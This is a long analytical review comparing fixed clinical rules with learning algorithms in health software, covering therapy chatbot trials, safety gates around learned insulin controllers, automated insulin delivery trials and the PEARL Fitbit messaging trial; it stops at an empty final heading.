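Suppose a fixed rule suits 60% of patients. A learner is right half the time for its first $k$ decisions and 95% of the time after that. After $n$ decisions, where $n$ is larger than $k$, the rule has been right $0.6n$ times on average. The learner is ahead when

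$$0.5k + 0.95(n-k) > 0.6n, \quad \text{so} \quad n > \frac{0.45}{0.35}\,k \approx 1.3k$$

If $k$ is 14, the learner and the rule are level after 18 decisions, with an average of 10.8 correct decisions each, and the learner is ahead from then on. At two decisions a day, as in the tooth-brushing program Oralytics, they would be level after nine days. After 60 decisions, the learner would have been right about 51 times and the rule 36 times.

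Less favourable assumptions can delay the break-even point or prevent the learner from reaching it:

| Assumption | Decisions needed to draw level |
|---|---|
| Original example, $k = 14$ | 18 |
| Measurements twice as noisy, $k = 56$ | 72 |
| Learner reaches 65% instead of 95% | 42 |
| Each early mistake also cancels two correct decisions | 58 |
| Treatment ends after 12 decisions | Never (6 correct against 7.2) |

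The number of observations needed to detect a difference between actions grows with the square of the noise. If the noise doubles, the learner needs about four times as many decisions to determine which action is better.

If the rule's mistakes are as serious as the learner's, their seriousness is no reason to prefer the rule, and the break-even point stays at 18. The point moves when the learner's early mistakes are worse, for instance by trying a dose that no clinician would have put in a rule. If a bad choice causes permanent harm or leads the patient to delete the app, later successes may never make up for it.

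Learning can be slow. Participants in LowSalt4Life 2 were expected to reach only two to four decision points a week, and the algorithm first updated after two months, partly because computing time was expensive. It would therefore make roughly 17 to 35 decisions for each participant before learning anything about them. Even if that update raised its accuracy from 50% to 95%, it would take about 11 weeks to catch up with the rule in the example. Data from earlier participants can shorten the learning period for people who join a trial later, if the two groups respond similarly.

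The average also obscures the fact that only the 40% of patients whom the rule doesn't suit gain from learning. The rule is wrong every time for them, so the learner does better almost immediately, but it never catches up for the other 60%, for whom the rule is right every time. If clinicians can identify the 40% beforehand, say by age or a blood test, they can add a condition to the rule. The case for learning is strongest when clinicians can identify these patients only by seeing how they respond.

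### Keeping some randomness in the policy

If an app stops exploring and never sends evening prompts, its records can't show that evening prompts have started to work. Some researchers therefore want the software to keep making random choices even after it has learned a good deal.

Wolf and colleagues study policies that set a probability for each action and never let it reach 0 or 1. Their second reason for randomness is that an occasional prompt when a strict rule would send nothing may keep people engaged, and varying the prompts might stop people from getting used to them. Probabilities also leave clinicians room to consider factors outside the model, such as side effects or insurance. The paper develops a statistical method for finding such policies, so the benefit to engagement is an argument for using them rather than a finding.

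Choosing at random sometimes delivers the worse option, and how much that matters depends on the treatment. In the example with two messages, suppose A really leads to a walk 60% of the time and B 30%. Sending B at a tenth of decision points would mean three fewer walks per 100 messages than always sending A. That loss may be acceptable for finding out whether B improves, but a similar proportion of badly chosen insulin doses would not be.

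Software can also randomize its actions without learning. For the first two months of LowSalt4Life 2, the app sent a notification on 80% of arrivals at a shop or restaurant, whatever the person had done before. A fixed rule with a random draw can therefore vary its prompts and produce evidence for the next version.

### Therapy chatbots that write their own replies

Researchers have tested policies that learn from rewards on outcomes such as daily step counts and reactions to a virtual spider. Therapy chatbots built on language models usually adapt by using the whole conversation as input instead, so even a locked model varies its replies. Unlike a script, which can only follow prewritten branches, a language model can respond to a problem nobody anticipated and mention details the person gave ten messages earlier.

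In 2025, Dartmouth College researchers Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau published *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, which Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes as the first clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and assigned 106 to a chatbot named Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily reminders to use it for four weeks, then kept access without reminders for another four. The developers had fine-tuned Therabot's language model on therapy dialogues selected by experts, so it had learned to resemble good therapy rather than learning by trial and error which replies reduce symptoms.

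The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points after four weeks with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. Doctors usually consider a fall of 5 points meaningful. The Therabot group's average fall was larger than that, but the difference between the groups was only about 3.5 points. For anxiety and concerns about weight, the differences between the groups after four weeks were just over 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered large.

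People who used the Therabot chatbot sent it 260 messages on average and rated their relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. Staff read every reply after Therabot sent it. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. That is about one correction for every 2,000 messages from participants, though participants may have read the bad reply before staff corrected it.

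The trial is good evidence that using Therabot was better than waiting, but it can't show that the language model caused the benefit. Participants also got daily reminders, exercises from established therapies and something to talk to at any hour, and a scripted chatbot could have provided all of these. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial comparing Therabot with an active control.

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, made a more direct comparison for Woebot's maker. They randomly assigned 160 adults to two weeks with either the usual rule-based chatbot or a version in which a language model wrote some of the replies. Users agreed with the chatbot's summary of their problem 98% of the time in the generative version and 69% in the rule-based one. This is the clearest evidence of what a language model adds. But satisfaction and users' sense of a bond with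 the chatbot were nearly the same in both groups, and the researchers didn't measure symptoms.

They also reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their safety rules. They disliked a few, including one to a user who had only mentioned being hungover. The chatbot suggested that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories", which no rule had covered. Language models may have more trouble with severe illness. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites an evaluation in which they responded worst to prompts involving delusions.

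Trials published in 2026 used tougher comparisons than a waiting list and had less impressive results. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested the app Limbic Care on 540 adults with anxiety or depression. The control group received the same therapy material as a PDF workbook. People opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, yet symptoms improved by similar amounts in both groups over six weeks. People who chose to use the app's personalized features had larger reductions in anxiety, but they may have differed from the others in motivation.

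*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialized therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment in 147 people over three weeks. Both chatbots reduced scores on the main depression scale by a little under half a standard deviation compared with no treatment. The difference between the two chatbots was close to zero, although a trial this small could have missed a modest difference. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on anxiety or well-being.

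A larger trial found no benefit, though its chatbot provided information on maternal health, not therapy. According to Yesil Science's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026), 400 people who were pregnant or had a young baby received either a children's book every month or the chatbot. After a year, the groups had nearly identical anxiety and depression scores.

Part of the explanation may be that the chatbots personalize less than they seem to. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which the chatbots showed a great deal of empathy but didn't consistently adapt cognitive behavioural therapy techniques to the individual.

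Pooled results don't show that generative chatbots reduce symptoms more than scripted ones. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies. Rule-based chatbots reduced depression by 0.27 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.51. The estimate for language models was higher, at 0.41, but its interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, so the data were compatible with anything from serious harm to a very large benefit. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found a similar pattern in adolescents and young adults, with the most reliable effects coming from chatbots that retrieve their replies instead of generating them.

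More trials have since narrowed the range. Yesil Science's *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials of generative tools, in which depression fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The interval was 0.02 to 0.41, but a stricter calculation widened it to include zero. The effect on anxiety was smaller and not statistically significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias. The depression estimate is close to the 0.27 that Du and colleagues found for rule-based chatbots, although the two come from different trials with different comparison groups.

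## The case for learning inside fixed limits, and automated insulin delivery

A program that changes treatment has to measure the patient, choose an action and make sure the action is safe. Developers can write some of these parts by hand and train others on data, so they don't have to choose between rules and learning for the whole program. People who take this third position usually accept that patients differ in ways no one writing rules can foresee, but they also want a hospital to know beforehand what the software can never do.

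Developers have combined fixed rules with learning in at least four ways. A learned controller can propose actions that a fixed rule then checks. A learned model can take measurements that rules use to make decisions. Developers can train an algorithm on old records and freeze the result as a few short rules. A language model can draft rules for people and computers to test. Automated insulin delivery is the best case for comparing these designs because researchers have tried learning in almost every part of the control loop and have run randomized trials.

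### A learned controller behind a safety gate

A *safety gate* is a fixed rule that checks each action a learned controller proposes, then allows, trims or refuses it. The gate takes the proposed action and a few facts about the patient, and returns the action that the patient gets.

Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support via Digital Twin*, combined a learned controller with fixed safety checks for simulated patients. The controller, trained with a form of Q-learning, chooses among five treatments, one of them a placebo. The software then checks vital signs against fixed ranges, doses against limits, and drugs against a list of forbidden combinations. If a check fails, it falls back on a conservative treatment. It also requests expert input when the five models it uses to estimate a treatment's value disagree too much, which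 happened at about 13% of steps.

Qin and colleagues defined safety as the share of individual steps that passed the gate. In their first test, all five controllers scored 99.9%, including one that earned less than half the reward of the best (16.3 against 37.7). A hospital couldn't use this measure to choose between controllers. It would also miss harm that builds up over several steps, because it scores each step separately.

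The gate also stays the same when the patients change. Partway through a second test, Qin and colleagues made the new simulated patients up to 22 years older. The controller could learn from them, but the gate kept its old ranges.

Outdated or faulty data can make a gate fail too. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) combined rules with a learned model to flag prescriptions for drugs that prevent blood clots. Any prescription that breaks a rule gets a risk of 1, and the model estimates the risk of the others, so the model can add warnings but can't cancel those from the rules. In the pilot, 84 of the 667 alerts were technically wrong, for reasons that included old laboratory results and errors in calculating treatment duration. The team revised nine rules and added six, and all 88 alerts in the next test at that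 hospital were technically correct. At another hospital, 8 of 117 alerts were wrong. These alerts went to pharmacists, who could ignore a bad one, but an automatic gate that used last month's kidney test could allow a dose that today's result should block.

### Learned measurement, written decisions

In the second arrangement, a learned model turns raw signals into a few readable facts, and written rules then use those facts to recommend an action.

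*Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations* (Jannati, Toro-Serey and colleagues, 2026) describes Linus Health's tablet test for memory and thinking problems. The patient repeats three words, draws two clocks and recalls the words. From the pen strokes and speech, the software computes about 2,000 features, such as drawing speed and pauses. Learned models use these features to place the patient in a green, yellow or red tier. The clinician sees the tier, the clock drawings, the component scores and the recalled words, and can play back the recording. The rules that recommend tests and referrals use these readable elements, not the 2,000 features.

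A measurement error carries through to the decision. The patient gets up to three points for recalled words and up to two for the clock, and a total of 4 or 5 is green, 2 or 3 yellow, and 0 or 1 red. Someone who recalls all three words and gets one point for the clock should score 4, which is green. If the speech recognizer misses two of the words, the total falls to 2, which is yellow, and if it misses all three, the total falls to 1, which is red. The rules would then recommend a diagnostic work-up for a person with a normal score, even though every rule worked as written. Jannati and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically tested the scoring on people with strong non-American accents or with speech disorders such as dysarthria. A clinician can correct the score after playing the recording, but only if they suspect a problem in the first place.

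In the study, five neurologists rated the recommendations, not the measurements, on a scale from 1 to 9. A median of at least 7 counted as appropriate, and two of the nine pathways scored lower. The pathway for people with normal scores got a 6. The pathway for referral for new Alzheimer's drugs got a 5, and it predated the published guidance on who should receive them. The developers have since rewritten that pathway, which did not require retraining the models.

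### Policies that developers learn once and freeze

In the third arrangement, software learns a short list of rules from patient records, and the list changes only when developers release a new one. Rudin describes a list of this kind, with three rules for predicting rearrest. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) compares several methods for learning such lists. CORELS produces an ordered list of if-then rules. RiskSLIM gives each condition a small whole number of points, and Optimal Checklists gives every condition one point. A committee can read any of these lists before release.

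These methods can usually choose only from conditions that someone has prepared. If the data contain a patient's current lung function but not the decline from their best result, the algorithm can't find a rule about decline.

They also mostly learn predictions, and learning a treatment policy is harder. If doctors always reduced a dose for patients with kidney disease, the records can't show what the full dose would have done to those patients. Qin and colleagues therefore limit their controller to actions that appear often enough in the training records for similar patients, so it can't discover a better treatment that clinicians rarely tried. Freezing the policy as short rules also brings back the problem of two patients with the same record who need different treatment.

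### Rules drafted by a language model

A language model can suggest rules that nobody wrote in advance. In AgentScore, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues' method, the model receives a description of the problem and suggests rules in a restricted format. Fixed statistical checks on patient data accept or reject each rule, and the output is a short checklist with one point per item. AgentScore outperformed existing methods for generating scores on eight prediction tasks, and established guideline scores on two more.

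One of its checklists predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis. It uses FEV₁, the amount of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the predicted value:

- FEV₁ has fallen by at least 15% from the best value in five years.
- FEV₁ is 50% or lower.
- FEV₁ is 30% or lower.
- The patient has had intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home.

Two points mean high risk. Anyone with an FEV₁ of 30% or lower meets both the second and third conditions, so that measurement alone is enough to classify a patient as high risk. A clinician can see this in a minute and ask whether it is reasonable. But a readable checklist still needs careful documentation. This checklist is described as a one-year score in the paper's text and a three-year score in the caption.

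In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the language model write a whole program. The model gets a statistical summary of the training data, adds thresholds from medical knowledge, and drafts rules as ordinary code. After each test, it makes a small edit in response to the errors. The system keeps every valid version and selects one by applying validation criteria in a fixed order. If a hospital starts recording a new measurement, the model begins from the last validated version. The programs performed comparably to leading methods, with the clearest advantages on small samples and rare outcomes.

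Both methods depend on the quality of the tests. A language model can produce a hundred plausible rules in minutes, and if none has real value, about five will still pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. Repeated edits against the same validation data cause a similar problem. Testing the final version on new patients would expose many of the rules that passed by chance. Neither paper tested rules that choose a treatment.

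### How an automated insulin pump chooses a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the body over years, and too much can cause confusion, seizures or death within hours. Most trials measure the percentage of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, called *time in range*, and the percentage of time it is below 70.

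An automated system repeats four steps, typically every few minutes:

1. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose. It measures the fluid between cells, so it lags slightly behind the blood.
2. A *control law*, the formula that turns readings into doses, calculates how much insulin to give.
3. The software allows for *insulin on board*, meaning insulin from earlier doses that is still working.
4. If glucose is low, or the software predicts that it soon will be, the pump suspends delivery.

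Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm*, group control laws into three families. A PID controller bases the dose on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been away from it, and how fast it is changing. Fuzzy logic blends the results of if-then rules. *Model predictive control* uses a model of the body to forecast glucose under different plans, and picks the plan that minimizes a cost such as

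$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\hat G_k - G^*\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}u_k^2, \qquad 0 \le u_k \le u_{\max}$$

Here $\hat G_k$ is the forecast glucose $k$ steps ahead, $G^*$ is the target, and $u_k$ is the insulin dose at step $k$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the controller more cautious, and $u_{\max}$ is a hard limit on each dose. The pump gives only the first dose of the plan, takes a new reading and calculates again.

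Such a controller is a fixed rule if its settings are fixed. It gives the same dose for the same inputs, but no clinician could work out that dose in their head. Hospitals that accept these pumps already rely on fixed software whose output their staff can't predict in detail.

Allowing for active insulin matters because injected insulin keeps working for hours. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control*, tested a predictive controller on 100 virtual patients with large meals, sensor noise and pump errors. The controller had performed well in easier simulations, but in this test the patients were at high risk of low glucose. The researchers added a calculator for insulin on board and an automatic adjustment to the weight on caution, which corresponds to $\lambda$ above. With these changes, the virtual patients spent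 86% of the time in range with a low risk of low glucose.

### Which part of the pump learns

With a fixed control law, the clinician usually enters settings such as the background insulin rate, how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and how much carbohydrate one unit covers. If the patient's needs change, someone has to update the settings.

Other devices adapt these quantities themselves. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) describes the iLet bionic pancreas, which needs only the user's body weight to start and then continually adapts its doses to the user. Before eating, the user reports only whether the meal has a usual amount of carbohydrate, more, or less. The device immediately gives about 75% of the insulin it estimates for the meal. Neither the user nor the clinician can change a dose, and the algorithm has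 a maximum dose. The device learns continuously, but within an algorithm and limits that people designed.

A neural network can replace the control law itself. Researchers at the University of Virginia ran an existing predictive controller for about 4.5 million simulated days and trained a network to give the same doses. The result, called the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas, is a locked copy of a fixed control law. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network calculates a dose in 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 8.3 for the original, which makes it easier to run on a small pump. A network trained this way lacks the original's readable equations, but it doesn't have to learn by trying out doses on patients.

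de Farias and Bessa (2022), in *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, propose something more ambitious, a network that goes on adapting during use and needs no model of the patient's body. They support it with a mathematical analysis of stability. Such an analysis can show that errors stay bounded under stated assumptions, which is useful but different from a trial showing that patients avoid low glucose.

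Developers can also keep the control law fixed and use a learned model for the measurement. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, used a neural network to detect meals that the user hadn't reported and to recommend insulin for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, on average 26 minutes after they began. About one in six of its detections was false, so the system could give insulin for food the user hadn't eaten. In a randomized crossover trial, low glucose didn't differ significantly between this system and model predictive control.

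Even the safety layer can be learned. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial of two exercise-aware systems. Both used a neural network to predict low glucose and suspend insulin delivery. One adjusted insulin continuously using heart rate and movement, while the other asked the user to confirm exercise and then applied preset reductions. Over 76 hours, time in range was 71.2% for the continuous system and 75.5% for the one with preset reductions, and time below 70 mg/dL was 0.96% and 1.30%, respectively. Because both systems used the learned safety layer, the trial can't show whether that layer helped.

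### What the insulin trials found

Three randomized trials illustrate the main designs. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* tested model predictive control in daily life. The bionic pancreas trial by Russell and colleagues compared an adaptive device with usual care. The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes the neural-network trial, which took place in a hotel. Each person used both the network and the controller it copies.

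| Device | People and duration | Comparison | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 36 adults, 12 days on each treatment | Pump with a glucose sensor | 69% against 61% | 1.6% against 3.5% |
| Bionic pancreas | 219 people on the device and 107 on usual care, 13 weeks | Usual insulin treatment with a sensor | 65% against 54% | 1.8% in both groups |
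| Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | 15 adults, 20 hours on each controller | The controller it copies | 86.1% against 87.3% | 1.9% against 1.8% |

The figures can't be used to rank the devices, because the people, settings and durations were different. A supervised day in a hotel is a much easier test than three months at home.

In the bionic pancreas trial, the difference of 11 percentage points meant 2.6 more hours in range each day. Glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average glucose over recent months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Ten people using the device had a severe low, in which confusion left them needing someone else's help, and two people in the usual-care group had three between them. The rates were 17.7 events per 100 participant-years with the device and 10.8 with usual care. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a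 rough calculation from these counts suggests that the true rate with the device could be anywhere from half to six times the rate with usual care. The trial provides convincing evidence about high glucose but much weaker evidence about severe lows, which were rare.

It also can't show how much of the benefit came from adaptation. Only 30% of the usual-care group had a pump that partly automated insulin delivery, and the others used manual pumps or injections. Automation alone can have a similar effect. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* cites a trial of 102 children aged two to five, in which Control-IQ increased time in range by 12.4 percentage points compared with usual care.

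More direct tests of adaptation have been disappointing. *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery* (2022) tested a controller that adapted weekly to the user's data and concluded that the adaptation needed refinement. Rodrigues and colleagues report two crossover trials of calculators that learn from past meals to recommend the next dose. In the PEPPER trial, time in range was 62.5% with PEPPER and 58.4% with a standard calculator, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the ABC4D trial, which 33 people completed, time in range rose by 0.1 percentage points with ABC4D and by 1.9 with a calculator that didn't adapt. People accepted 78.7% of ABC4D's meal doses and 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, so distrust may have hidden some benefit.

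Given identical inputs, the neural network's doses differed from those of the controller it copied by an average of 0.031 units per hour. This is good evidence that a network can imitate a trusted control law. But a copy has little opportunity to improve on the original, and 15 people are too few to detect rare failures.

Rodrigues and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which six adults used a smaller network, AIDANET, for one week and their usual commercial pumps for another. In a comparison on past data, 99% of AIDANET's small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and the doses did not differ when glucose was below 70. If a pump issues a command every five minutes, the remaining 1% is about three commands a day. Without reporting meals, participants spent 67.7% of the time in range.

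Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed seven trials and found no consistent advantage of AI over experts or established devices. One of the clearest improvements came from a voice assistant that applied clinicians' rules for adjusting insulin.

### Pumps that need no meal reports

Most current research aims to remove the work that users still have to do. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, notes that automated systems still rely on people to report meals and exercise, and describes a new consensus framework for *fully closed-loop* systems, which would not need those reports. The framework doesn't prescribe a technology, so either a hand-written algorithm or a neural network could qualify.

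There is some evidence that automated insulin delivery can work without meal reports. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, randomized adults after 12 weeks on an open-source system running oref1, an algorithm whose code anyone can read. *Insulin aspart compared with faster aspart in fully closed loop insulin pump* reports the main result, that using the system without meal reports was non-inferior to using it with them, meaning that any loss was smaller than a margin the researchers had set beforehand.

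Commercial systems are at an earlier stage. The first human trial of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm, with 24 adults over three three-week phases, suggests that it may keep glucose on target without users reporting meals (Bellini, 2026, in *Diabetes Dialogue*). In another trial, of 24 people with type 2 diabetes, a system from Insulet increased time in range by 24% over injections, according to MedTech Dive. Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D* reports that a randomized trial of the system has begun and will enrol up to 350 adults.

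Automation itself has stronger support in type 2 diabetes. Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten randomized trials with 786 adults and found that automated delivery increased time in range by 22 percentage points compared with conventional treatment. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 people on dialysis, in which a fully closed-loop system raised time in range from 37.7% to 52.8%. Time below 70 mg/dL was 0.1%, compared with 0.2% on usual treatment. One person had an episode of severe low blood glucose during the closed-loop period, while the algorithm wasn't running. For type 1 diabetes, Wilmot, Beltrand and colleagues (2026), in *Tubeless automated insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections*, found that adults and children could move directly from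 injections to an automated pump, with clinical benefit and no safety concerns. These trials compare automation with less automation, so they don't show whether the controller should learn.

### Five permitted doses and one dangerous total

The main weakness of a safety gate is that it can allow every action in a sequence that is harmful as a whole. Insulin is a clear example because a dose keeps working long after the pump delivers it.

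Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours. The person's glucose is 220 at noon and the target is 120, so they need 2.5 units. A badly trained controller proposes one unit every half hour while glucose is above 150. The gate allows up to one unit at a time and blocks any dose when glucose is below 100.

The second gate in the table also limits the total. It allows a dose $u$ only if

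$$u \le \frac{G-120}{40} - I$$

where $G$ is current glucose and $I$ is the insulin still active. The fraction is the total amount of insulin the person needs now, and the gate subtracts what is already working.

| Time | Glucose, single-dose limit only | Dose | Glucose, total limit added | Active insulin before the dose | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 220 | 1 | 220 | 0 | 1 |
| 12:30 | 215 | 1 | 215 | 0.88 | 1 |
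| 13:00 | 205 | 1 | 205 | 1.63 | 0.5 |
| 13:30 | 190 | 1 | 193 | 1.81 | 0 |
| 14:00 | 170 | 1 | 180 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 15:00 | 120 | 0 | 155 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 16:00 | 70 | 0 | 130 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 16:30 | 50 | 0 | 123 | 0.06 | 0 |

The first gate passes all five doses, and each looks reasonable at the time. They total five units, twice what the person needs. At 15:30 glucose is 95 and the gate would block another dose, but almost 1.9 units are still active, enough to lower glucose by another 75. Suspending delivery can't remove them. In this simplified model, which ignores food and the body's own defences, glucose would reach 20 by 18:00, yet the controller would have a perfect safety score by Qin and colleagues' definition.

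With the total limit, the gate cuts the third dose to half a unit and blocks the rest. Glucose settles at 120 by five o'clock, even though the controller is as bad as before.

The total limit depends on the figure of 40 being correct. If exercise doubled the effect of insulin to 80 mg/dL per unit, the gate would still allow about 2.1 units, and glucose would end near 50. A device could estimate the effect from data, but then the limit would depend on a learned measurement. The gate would also block insulin that someone with a glucose of 120 needs because they are about to eat. Developers can raise the limit when the user reports a meal or a network detects one, but a false detection would allow insulin that the person doesn't need.

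A simple cap on total insulin doesn't rely on these estimates, but it has to be high enough for people who need large doses. PEPPER's safety limits restricted a median of 5% of its recommended doses. In the bionic pancreas trial, two children had long periods of high glucose while the device was giving the most insulin its algorithms allowed, and doctors had to prescribe an additional long-acting insulin.

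## Trials of learned and rule-chosen health messages

Health messages allow a cleaner test of learning than insulin pumps do. Researchers can give the same library of messages to two programs, one that chooses by a fixed rule and one that chooses by a learned policy. If people using the learned program then walk more or smoke less than those using the fixed one, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the method of choosing made the difference.

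Few trials have compared learned and rule-chosen health messages. The largest is PEARL, which Google researchers ran in the Fitbit app. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 13,463 American adults between February and June 2024. They were aged 22 to 60 and reported averaging fewer than 8,000 steps a day. For 60 days, each participant received either no study messages or messages chosen at random, by a fixed rule, or by reinforcement learning. Everyone kept the app's ordinary notifications.

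### How PEARL chose its messages

All three message groups got one message a day from the same library of about 155. The messages covered six themes, including planning, ability and "physical opportunity" (places and chances to be active). They arrived at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., so the software had 12 combinations of theme and time to choose from.

The fixed rule used a survey that participants filled in when they joined. The survey scored each participant from 1 to 5 on each theme, and a high score meant that the theme was not much of a barrier. The rule subtracted each score from 5 to get a "barrier score", then picked a theme at random each day, with each theme's chance proportional to its barrier score.

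Suppose someone scores 2 on planning, 3 on social opportunity and 4 on the other four themes. Their barrier scores are 3, 2 and four 1s, totaling 9. The rule sends this person a planning message on 33% of days, compared with 17% under random choice. It still sends messages about the four themes that hardly hold them back on 44% of days. The rule also picked the person's preferred time of day 70% of the time. Its probabilities stayed the same for all 60 days, whatever the person did.

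The learned policy predicted how each of the 12 combinations would change the person's steps over the next 24 hours, relative to their usual level. It used the survey answers and other information such as age, recent step counts and reactions to earlier messages. The researchers retrained it every week on data from everyone in the learning group.

The policy also explored by choosing some messages at random, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. Its definition implies 70% to 80%, while a remark just after it implies 20% to 30%. If the higher figure is right, most people in the learning group received mostly random messages, and the trial probably understates how effective the policy could be.

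### Steps in the first and second months

Participants averaged about 5,600 steps a day before the trial. The group figures below come from the preprint *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025).

| Group | Enrolled | Analysed | Daily steps, month 1 | Daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 3,304 | 1,813 (55%) | 6,050 | 5,949 |
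| Random choice | 3,337 | 1,902 (57%) | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Fixed rule | 3,419 | 2,003 (59%) | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Learned policy | 3,403 | 1,993 (59%) | 6,282 | 6,096 |

The group that received no messages walked over 400 more steps a day in the first month than before the trial. The season may explain part of this increase, since enrolment ran from winter into summer. The useful figures are therefore the differences between groups, adjusted for each group's starting step count.

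In month 1, the learning group gained 238 more steps a day than the rule group (p = 0.002). The researchers had chosen month 2 for their primary outcome, when the gap was 135 steps (p = 0.098, or 0.195 after correcting for several comparisons). The standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −25 to 295 steps, so the true advantage in month 2 could be zero or as large as in month 1. A similar trial would need to analyse about 5,700 people per group, nearly three times as many as PEARL did, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 135 steps.

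The learning group also walked 210 more steps a day in month 2 than the group without messages (p = 0.01). The journal article's abstract presents this as a prespecified primary analysis, but it isn't among the four primary comparisons in the preprint, none of which was statistically significant. The researchers registered the trial with ClinicalTrials.gov only retrospectively, although they had posted a protocol, *Evaluating PEARL* (Emir-Farinas, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2024), on another registry.

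### Exclusions and fading effects

The analysis covers 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled. The researchers left out anyone whose Fitbit showed 8,000 or more daily steps before the trial. That shouldn't bias the comparison, because the messages couldn't have affected earlier steps. They also required at least seven days with 500 or more steps in the month before the trial and in each month of it. That second requirement could bias the comparison, because if irritating messages led some people to take off their Fitbits, the analysis would leave out the people the messages had served worst.

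The rule and learning groups kept almost the same share of their members, 58.6%, so the comparison between them, which matters most here, shows no obvious sign of this problem. The group without messages kept a smaller share, and more of its members withdrew, perhaps because they realized they weren't getting anything. The results apply to people who keep wearing a Fitbit, and 86% of those analysed were women.

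PEARL's advantage was largest in the first month, although a learner should improve as it collects data. Pooling may explain the strong start, because people who enrolled in May could get a policy trained on data from those who enrolled in February. The advantage may then have shrunk as people got used to the messages, or it may hardly have shrunk at all. When Lee and colleagues fitted a daily trend, the learning group's lead over the group without messages fell by only 0.6 steps per day, a decline that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70).

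### What 135 steps a day is worth

At a typical pace of 100 steps a minute, 135 steps takes less than a minute and a half, and is about 2.4% of what participants walked before the trial. Lee and colleagues argue that a lasting increase of 200 to 300 steps could improve health across a large population. They base this on studies in which people who walked more had less disease, but some of those people may have walked more because they were healthier. The month 2 advantage over the rule is below that range, and the trial was too short to show that it lasts. PEARL also didn't measure health outcomes.

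A small benefit could still be worth having. Once the software exists, choosing a better message for one more person costs almost nothing, and the better message takes that person no more effort than a badly chosen one.

### A rule that did no better than chance

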